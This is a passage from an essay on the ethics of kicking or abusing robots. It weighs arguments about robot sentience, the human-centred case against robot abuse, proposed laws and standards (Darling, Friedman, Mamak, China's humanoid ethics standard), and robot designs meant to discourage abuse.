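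Danaher's argument depends on treating like cases alike. We think a dog can feel pain because it yelps when hurt and recoils from things that cause pain. If a robot does the same, we must either give it similar protection or stop treating this behaviour as evidence about the dog. If we stop, we will have to rely on some other behaviour, which a robot might also show. Danaher applies this argument even to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that act exactly like humans but have no experiences. He thinks we should treat them as we treat anyone else, because we could never have enough evidence that they were zombies. Carissa Véliz, whom Nyholm and colleagues cite, takes the opposite view that machines are "moral zombies" and therefore not moral patients.

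Under ethical behaviourism, a robot that cries out is not necessarily a moral patient. Danaher imagines a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see the friend running and jumping the next day, you have good reason to think the limp was fake. The man's robot would fail a similar test if it cried out at each kick but never learned to keep away from him. Danaher thinks the standard may be quite low, and that robots may soon meet it if they have not already.

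He also argues that a robot's material and origin cannot disqualify it from having moral status. If you learned that your spouse of twenty years was a silicon-based alien, you would not be entitled to mistreat them. Children whose parents had edited their genes would have the same moral status as other children, even though someone had partly designed them.

Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that material and origin matter as evidence, even if they do not matter in themselves. He argues that we judge a being sentient when sentience best explains its behaviour, rather than by matching its behaviour to another being's. This is why we think hamsters, lions and dogs are all sentient, although they behave very differently. Smids imagines a robot that looks for food like a hamster, roars like a lion when hit and wags its tail like a dog. It resembles no single animal, but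 if a robot dog with the same processor were sentient, this robot would be too. The best explanation of a robot's behaviour should take into account all the evidence, including how people built it.

Smids compares two explanations of why a realistic robot dog screams when someone kicks it:

- It feels pain.
- Its designers built it to scream when someone hits it.

The second explanation is clearly better, since designers can make a robot scream without making it feel pain, and nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain. The robot also lacks the nerves and brain that enable a real dog to feel pain. Nobody designed the dog to act as if it were in pain, and it shares much of its biology and evolutionary history with us. Smids does not claim that a designed machine could never be sentient. His argument is compatible with Danaher's judgement about the alien, because nobody programmed the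 alien to seem loving.

Danaher already counts observable brain activity as behaviour, so he could try to count a robot's inner workings too. The robot dog and the real dog would then no longer behave alike, and he would have to give up his claim that what goes on inside a robot does not matter ethically.

Smids's argument is persuasive for the man's robot, whose cry is a recording, but less so for behaviour that nobody planned. Danaher notes that machine learning may produce robots with no clearly interpretable purpose. Suppose a robot began to hide from an owner who hit it, although no engineer had programmed it to do so. It might have learned to hide because its training penalised damage. That explanation would not settle whether the robot felt anything, because natural selection also acted against animals that failed to avoid injury, and many animals evolved to feel pain.

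### How uncertain robot sentience is

DeGrazia thinks we cannot rule out conscious robots, because we do not know enough about how minds relate to bodies. Some people believe that consciousness requires living tissue or a soul, and if they are right, ordinary robots will never have it. DeGrazia assumes that other materials might support consciousness, but accepts that this could be false.

The case is stronger for robots that contain living neural tissue. Smids describes how Kevin Warwick grew networks of neurons from rat foetuses and connected them to a robot. Warwick has speculated that a network with as many neurons as a human brain might be conscious. Smids thinks it is reasonable to take this possibility seriously, because we know that biological brains can be conscious but do not know whether silicon ones can.

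We cannot settle the matter by asking the robot. Harris recounts that in 1960 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed teaching a robot English, teaching it not to lie, and then asking it whether it had feelings. Modern robots can talk fluently, but a robot that has learned from human writing may say it has feelings because people say they do, and its manufacturer can train it to deny having any.

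Some researchers therefore examine how AI systems work instead of what they say. In a 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed listing the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checking which ones a system has. One such theory holds that a conscious system makes selected information available to many of its parts at once. This method can make us more or less confident that a system is conscious, but it is only as reliable as the theories, which disagree with one another. Even a system that satisfied every theory might not be sentient, because it could have experiences that felt neither good nor bad.

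In 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts about when a computer system with subjective experience might exist. The median forecast was a 20% chance by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Many of the respondents study digital minds, so they may take the idea more seriously than other researchers do. The forecasts were also for at least one such system existing anywhere, which is much more likely than a particular household robot being conscious.

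### Consciousness and moral appearance

Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, distinguishes whether a system is conscious from its "moral appearance", how far people see a mind in it and respond accordingly. A robot's gaze, closeness and touch can make it appear conscious, but if moral status depends on experience, having a body is irrelevant. A program in a data centre could therefore be a more serious candidate for moral patienthood than a humanoid with simple software, even if people feel sorry only for the humanoid.

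A robot could also be sentient without appearing to be, for example if its manufacturer had silenced its cries. Nyholm and colleagues report Danaher's view that a robot that hides a capacity it has is more worrying than one that fakes a capacity it lacks.

Küçükuncular argues that claims about consciousness need unusually strong evidence, but that researchers can study people's responses to robots without assuming any robot is conscious. He thinks these responses can create duties, such as a duty not to manipulate people, even without credible evidence that robots are conscious. This supports the part of Friedman's argument that concerns people, because whether kicking a robot harms the person who does it depends on whether the robot appears to be a moral patient. Experiments on how people see robots cannot prove her claim that the robot is only a perceived patient, because that claim is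 about the robot's actual moral status.

### If the chance of sentience is small

Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that a certain model of robot feels pain when someone kicks it. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If 100,000 owners each kick their robot once a day for a year, the expected number of painful kicks is

100,000 × 365 × 0.0001 = 3,650

But the robots all have the same design, so probably either none of the 36.5 million kicks hurts or nearly all of them do. The average of 3,650 painful kicks combines a very likely outcome in which no robot suffers with a very unlikely one in which the owners cause an enormous amount of pain.

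People lose very little by not kicking robots for fun, so even a small chance of causing pain may be a good enough reason to stop. The same small chance would not justify a large sacrifice. Smids warns that if we give robots more moral status than they have, we may spend time and money on them that people need, and someone might even risk their life to save a robot.

The chance that the man's simple robot is sentient adds very little to the case against kicking it. Its cry is a recording, so removing the speaker would hardly change the chance that it feels pain. That chance therefore cannot explain why kicking a robot that cries out seems worse than kicking a silent one. Friedman's argument could explain the difference, because it depends on how the robot seems.

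If a more advanced robot might be sentient, Friedman's claim that the person is the only actual patient would be in doubt, and mistreating the robot would be more likely to harm the person's character. Sweeney objects that a man who believes a cry is a recording is not learning to ignore real pain. That objection does not cover a man who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the pain is real and kicks the robot anyway. He is getting used to risking another being's pain for his own amusement. He is reckless even if the robot feels nothing, just as someone who fires a rifle into a wood where people might be walking is reckless even if the wood is empty.

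### Whether it protects the robot for the wrong reason

Flattery discusses three philosophers who object that the human-centred argument protects robots for our sake instead of theirs. Coeckelbergh appeals to the intuition that our reason for giving something moral consideration should come "at least also" from its own well-being or status, not only from ours. John-Stewart Gordon considers it a "great weakness" that the argument gives the robot no moral claim. Gunkel objects that Darling's proposal to protect social robots for our sake puts humans at the centre and "instrumentalizes others", meaning it treats them as mere tools for improving people.

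This objection, like Schopenhauer's complaint about Kant, is convincing when the victim is a dog, because the dog's pain is the more important reason not to beat it.

Flattery replies that a robot gives us no such reason if, as the argument assumes, the properties view is correct and robots cannot be sentient. The robot then has no moral claim for us to ignore, and using it to protect people is no worse than using any other tool. Critics can reject these assumptions, but Flattery thinks it is unfair to reject the argument merely because it depends on them.

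This is a good reply to Gordon and Gunkel, but they can still dispute the assumptions. Gunkel's charge that the argument puts humans at the centre can also be made against his own view. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, questions whether robots' moral standing should rest on how humans relate to them. If it does, their standing still depends on humans, even if the people who protect robots are not thinking of themselves.

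Coeckelbergh's version is harder to answer because it also concerns people's motives. Suppose a girl is about to hit a robot dog, but stops when it whimpers. If she feels sorry for it, she is acting on the sympathy that Flattery wants people to keep. But she might stop only because a teacher told her that hitting robots makes people callous, which would be sensible but may not involve any sympathy. The human-centred argument may therefore work best when people are not thinking about it. Parents could encourage the girl's sympathy without lying to her about what the robot feels, much as they encourage children to care about characters in stories. The argument would then justify her behaviour without being her reason for it.

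The complaint becomes stronger if there is a real chance that the robot is sentient. The effects on people would still be a good reason not to kick it, but an incomplete one, because the kick might also hurt the robot.

### Moral harm without a victim

According to the human-centred argument, a person can suffer moral harm by treating a robot in a way that would wrong it if it were as it seems. The person need not actually wrong the robot, so the argument applies even to robots that nobody can wrong.

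An act can affect a person's character even if it has no victim. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give electric shocks to a man in another room. The man was working with Milgram and received no shocks. Many volunteers continued to the highest level, and some became very distressed. Critics such as Diana Baumrind worried about what the experiment did to the volunteers. If a volunteer had returned every week and grown used to the man's cries, he would have become more callous without hurting anyone.

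Milgram's volunteers were supposed to believe that the shocks were real, whereas the man who kicks his robot believes that it feels nothing. The experiment therefore suggests that moral harm does not require a real victim, but it does not suggest that someone who believes there is no victim can be morally harmed. Whether the robot's owner can be depends on whether Flattery or Sweeney is right about the role of belief, not on the robot's moral status.

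The robot's status would matter if the man later regretted what he had done. If the robot cannot feel anything, he might still need to repair his own character and make amends to any people he has treated badly, but he would owe the robot nothing. If the robot is sentient, he has wronged it, and improving his own character would not be enough to make up for that.

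## Laws and robot designs meant to protect people from the harm

In many countries, it is a crime for people to beat their own dogs but not their own robots. Some writers want the law to treat the two cases more alike, to protect people rather than robots. Others would rather change how robots are designed, and some think both approaches are a mistake.

### Three proposals for legal protection

In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asks whether the law could protect robotic companions much as it protects animals. She points out that animal law often follows people's feelings rather than biology. Many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, and few people cared about saving whales until they heard recordings of whale song. A society that can protect some animals because people relate to them could protect some robots for the same reason.

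Darling's other reasons concern behaviour. A parent who stops a toddler from kicking a robot pet is partly protecting an expensive toy, but also discouraging behaviour the child might repeat with a cat or a classmate. A law would support such parents, and it might spare young children from seeing older children "torturing" a robot like the one they love at home. She also appeals to Kant's argument about cruelty to animals.

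Animal cruelty laws apply to owners as well as strangers, so a similar law for robots would forbid the man from kicking his own robot at home. But most of Darling's reasons do not apply to him, because no child is watching and the kick upsets nobody. Only Kant's reason is left, and no experiment has yet confirmed it for robots. The law would also be hard to enforce. A neighbour or vet may report a beaten dog, but the police would rarely hear about a kicked robot unless it recorded the kick and alerted them, which would greatly reduce privacy at home.

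Darling does not recommend a law, but she suggests that one might cover embodied, partly autonomous objects designed to interact socially with humans. This definition would leave out the military robots that soldiers grow fond of, and it might cover too many other things. Lawmakers would also have to define mistreatment. If they limited what owners may do with their robots, companies might invest less in developing them.

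Friedman's 2022 proposal would give negative rights only to humanoids. These rights, such as freedom from violence or discrimination, require others to leave the holder alone. She argues that people relate to humanoids in a human-like way, so treating them immorally may damage the moral fibre of individuals and of society. The right to freedom from violence would presumably still apply inside the owner's house, so kicking a humanoid in private would violate it.

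This argument may not require giving robots rights. A law can forbid people to demolish a historic building without giving the building rights, and it could forbid them to kick humanoids in the same way. The case for a right to freedom from discrimination is particularly weak. A café owner who turns a humanoid away is probably not suppressing any sympathy, so it is hard to see how this would make her a worse person. Friedman also limits the argument to humanoids, which leaves out the Pleo dinosaurs that people at Darling's workshop refused to hurt.

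Flattery uses the word "rights" more loosely, to mean any protection a society gives, including unwritten norms that people generally enforce. In this sense, a school that forbids pupils to hit the classroom robot has given the robot a right. Much of what Darling and Friedman want might therefore be possible without police enforcement.

In *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022), Kamil Mamak makes the narrowest proposal, a ban on violence towards life-like robots in public. Polish law, his example, forbids people to commit indecent acts, use indecent language or, in most places, drink alcohol in public, but lets them do all these things at home. Mamak thinks it should also forbid public violence towards robots, because many people find it unpleasant to watch even if they know that the robot feels nothing. His draft reads: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall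 be subject to punishment." The punishment would be a reprimand or a fine, without a criminal record, and the ban would not cover accidents or artistic performances.

Mamak uses "life-like" to mean robots that look like humans or animals. He prefers this to Darling's category of social robots because people can see what a robot looks like but cannot always tell what it is for. But his law would probably not protect the robot in one of his own opening examples, a Knightscope K5 security robot that a drunk man knocked down and repeatedly kicked in California in 2019, because the K5 is a tall, rounded cone with no face or limbs.

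Mamak says explicitly that violence against robots should stay legal in private, so his law would not apply to someone who abuses one at home. The law aims to protect people who would otherwise have to watch the abuse, not the abuser's character, which is at least as much at risk in private. This aim is easier to defend on present evidence, because experiments have shown that watching robot abuse makes people angry and uncomfortable but have not shown that committing it makes them crueller.

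The main objection is that discomfort is a poor reason to punish anyone. Mamak admits that spitting and screaming also upset people and that few places ban them. He answers that robot abuse is a new problem that may grow as robots become more lifelike and common. He also argues that anyone who rejects his ban because it is based on discomfort should reject existing public indecency laws too, but some people would willingly reject both.

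The ban could also apply to protesters. In *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (Monash Lens, 2023), Sparrow discusses a young woman who kicked a robot dog in the head. He thinks that when robots are increasingly used to spy on and police people, some hostility towards robots in public places may even be a sign of a healthy democracy. A demonstrator who kicked a police robot dog would break Mamak's law, which exempts artists but not political protesters.

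### Why property law does not do the same work

Mamak (2024) notes in *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law* that criminal law already protects robots as property. Flattery gives two reasons why this is not enough. Property law exists to prevent losses to owners, not to stop people from starting to treat each other worse, and it lets owners smash their own things. A man who invited his friends round every Friday to beat his own humanoid robot with a bat would break no property law, however callous they all became.

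The table compares the rules for a man who owns both a humanoid and a robot dog. The verdicts are reconstructions.

| Rule | Kicks the humanoid at home | Kicks the robot dog at home | Kicks the humanoid in a busy street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property law | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Law modelled on animal cruelty | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Friedman's negative rights | Forbidden | Not covered | Forbidden |
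| Mamak's ban | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Property law is more useful when the robot belongs to someone else. The company behind Rizzbot could sue the streamer who punched it without a special law for robots. Mamak's ban would also cover attacks by strangers that cause little damage.

### Whether the same reasoning would ban alcohol

Flattery's Indirect Robots Argument relies on a premise that also counts against having a third drink or working in a stressful job such as policing. If that premise were enough to justify a law, governments would apparently have to ban those too.

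Flattery replies that the argument concerns only the most lifelike robots, and that many other moral principles face the same problem when people try to turn them into law. He leaves open how much of morality the law should enforce. His reply limits which robots the law would protect, but it does not explain why a government should forbid kicking those robots while allowing drinking.

A better reply is that other reasons can outweigh a risk to other people, in law as in morality. Lawmakers should ask how good the evidence is, what people would lose, and how hard a ban would be to enforce. The evidence that alcohol contributes to violence is far stronger than any evidence about robots. Most governments still allow alcohol, because many people enjoy it and bans are hard to enforce, but they forbid riskier things such as drunk driving and selling spirits to children.

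People would lose very little if they had to stop kicking robots for fun, much less than if they had to stop drinking. But the evidence of harm is weak, unlike the evidence for alcohol, and enforcing a ban at home would be intrusive. The argument therefore does not justify banning alcohol, or yet justify banning people from kicking robots in private. Lawmakers sometimes act on limited evidence when the harm they fear is grave enough. In 2019, for example, Florida made it a crime to possess a childlike sex doll, even at home. The harm feared from kicking a robot, such as becoming ruder to relatives, is much less serious.

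### What governments have proposed

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethics of humanoid robots. It is one of nine planned standards for humanoids, and the public could comment from 3 to 9 December (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). The standard would mainly concern robots that work closely with people, such as those in elderly care and childcare.

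*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua, describes a planned Chinese standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. A robot would have to remind people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on, and it could not encourage emotional dependence. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one click. These rules are meant to protect people from robots that are too endearing, and none of the rules listed in the report would forbid users to hit a robot.

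An off switch for the robot's emotional mode could still affect a man who kicks his robot, because it might stop the cries. But a man who enjoys the cries would leave the mode on, and his character is the most worrying.

Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals, yet the state punishes cruelty to them. Such laws therefore do not rule out the protections Darling has in mind.

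### Making robots seem less sentient

Flattery thinks that people who accept the Indirect Robots Argument should be wary of using it to defend robot rights. If lifelike robots put people's character at risk, it would be strange to build many of them and then pass laws to manage the risk. Unlike the animals Kant wrote about, robots that whimper exist only if people choose to build them. Flattery therefore proposes a principle called Minimize Sentient Appearance, under which designers should, other things being equal, make robots seem as little sentient as possible. He thinks this would reduce the risk more effectively than rights would, and would avoid a bitter public argument about whether machines should have rights.

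Margaret Boden and colleagues had earlier proposed that designers should not use a robot's apparent emotions to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Their principle sounds similar to Flattery's, but they are worried about deception. A company could satisfy it by giving a humanoid a see-through panel that exposes its circuits, or just by telling users where to find them. Flattery's principle requires more, because he thinks people react to a cry even when they know it comes from a machine. The Chinese rule that robots must keep identifying themselves would satisfy Boden and colleagues, but it would do little to address Flattery's concern if the robot still screamed when kicked.

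The principle would not require designers to prevent every kind of attachment. People treat Roombas as pets, and in the 1970s many Americans bought pet rocks. Flattery is about involuntary reactions to apparent sentience, such as pity, which a rock does not provoke.

He also allows exceptions. A robot may need some lifelike features to provide health care that would not otherwise be feasible, and some robots might improve people's moral habits. He mentions Moxie, a robot meant to help children develop socially and emotionally, but thinks it is too early to judge its results. The robot seal Paro is perhaps a clearer example, since it could hardly comfort people with dementia if it did not respond to stroking. But exceptions can be narrow, since Paro might soothe patients just as well if it showed pleasure when stroked but did not react when hit.

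The strongest objection to Flattery's principle is that apparent suffering also restrains people. Many participants in the Pleo workshop refused to strike the dinosaurs, and they might have been less reluctant if the toys had been silent. If cries prevent more abuse than they encourage, removing them could lead to more kicking. Kicking a silent robot is fairly harmless if the harm comes from overriding sympathy, as Flattery believes, but it could be as bad as kicking any other robot if the harm comes from practising violence on something shaped like a person.

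### Robots that react to abuse

Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions* that robots in social settings must be able to recognise abuse and respond to it. Their reason is that many robots have a gendered voice or appearance, and a robot that seems female may reinforce violence against women if it handles abuse badly.

A robot could respond to abuse with a cry of distress, and there is some evidence that displays of emotion can bring help. In a 2020 experiment by Joe Connolly and colleagues, 30 participants saw a person who was secretly working with the researchers abuse a robot while other robots looked on. Participants were more likely to step in when the other robots acted sad than when they ignored the abuse, but they reported about the same amount of empathy for the abused robot in both cases. The sad robots may have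 shown participants that stepping in was appropriate, rather than made them feel sorrier for the victim. The experiment was small, and it tested the effect of the onlooking robots' reactions, not of cries from the abused robot.

There is less reason to think that a robot's display of distress deters the abusers themselves. In a 2016 study, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Most had been curious about how the robot would react or had enjoyed abusing it, and about half believed that it could perceive what they were doing. A child who wants to see a reaction may find a louder cry rewarding.

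Robots may discourage abuse better by becoming dull than by showing pain. In 2018 Hyunjin Ku and colleagues in South Korea described Shelly, a robot tortoise that children can pet and play with. When a child hits it, Shelly pulls its head and legs into its shell and stops playing. The researchers found that children abused it less when it hid for about 14 seconds. Hiding interrupts the child's fun without a show of pain that the child could enjoy or learn to ignore.

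A humanoid that sits down and stops responding for a few minutes also seems the most promising design for when a man kicks it in private. A cry cannot bring help if nobody else is in the house, and on Flattery's account it gives him something to harden himself against. Going unresponsive would avoid both problems, but he might become angrier and kick the robot again. Nobody appears to have tested such a robot on adults at home.

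### The case against protecting robots at all

Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that robots should remain property and have no rights. As Flattery summarises her view, treating robots like humans dehumanises people and diverts care and resources that people need. Bryson thinks it is possible, but unlikely, for someone to build a robot that suffers. She concludes that designers should avoid building such robots, at least ones that people can own, because owners should never have moral obligations to their robots.

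Kim and McGill's finding that emotionally capable machines can make people seem slightly less human gives Bryson some support, though it is a stronger objection to building such machines than to protecting them. Someone could also agree that a robot is only property and still want to limit what its owner may do with it, as the law does with historic buildings. Bryson's point about resources applies more to expensive protections than to a rule that only stops people from kicking robots.

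In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel considers the related fear that robot rights would erode the status and rights of humans. He thinks the fear is justified but can be eased, because the main threat comes from basing robots' rights on their individual characteristics. If rights depended on intelligence, for example, a clever robot might seem to deserve more of them than a person with a severe cognitive disability. Friedman's negative rights carry less of this risk because she bases them on how mistreating humanoids affects people.

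In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) agree with Bryson that human welfare should come first but object to her description of robots as slaves. They argue that nobody can dehumanise a thing that was never human, and that calling a robot a slave already treats it as a kind of person. They also think philosophers should stop debating robot rights, because the debate distracts from people whom machines harm now. Their examples include biased hiring software, badly paid workers who label the data that AI systems learn from, and robot vacuum cleaners that map people's homes.

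In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described how a Starship delivery robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get from the road onto the pavement. Birhane and van Dijk use this example and write that asking about the robot's rights in such a case is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim". In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane and two co-authors add that claims about robot rights could shield today's AI and robotics from legal accountability.

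Defenders of the human-centred argument can reply that they are also talking about human welfare. Birhane and van Dijk concede the central point when they conclude that if someone treats a robot as a slave, "the only possible victim" is that person, or perhaps society at large. They compare treating a robot this way to taking part in Milgram's experiment with fake electric shocks, after which one volunteer was so worried that he checked the newspaper for death notices. Their conclusion is very close to Friedman's claim that people are the moral patients of their own acts towards robots.

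The complaint about attention is harder to answer because it concerns priorities. Biased software and blocked ramps harm people who can describe what happened to them, while the harm from kicking robots is still mostly a prediction. Governments therefore have good reason to deal with those problems first, though the prediction may still be right.

Ackerman's case is also a useful test for any new law. Suppose she had shoved the robot out of her way. Starship's robots are boxes on wheels, so Mamak's ban on violence against "life-like" robots would not apply to her. But if the company had used robot dogs, she might have had to convince a court that her shove was not violent. A law meant to protect people would need a clear exception for anyone a robot is blocking, and it should not give the robot's owner a new reason to sue them.
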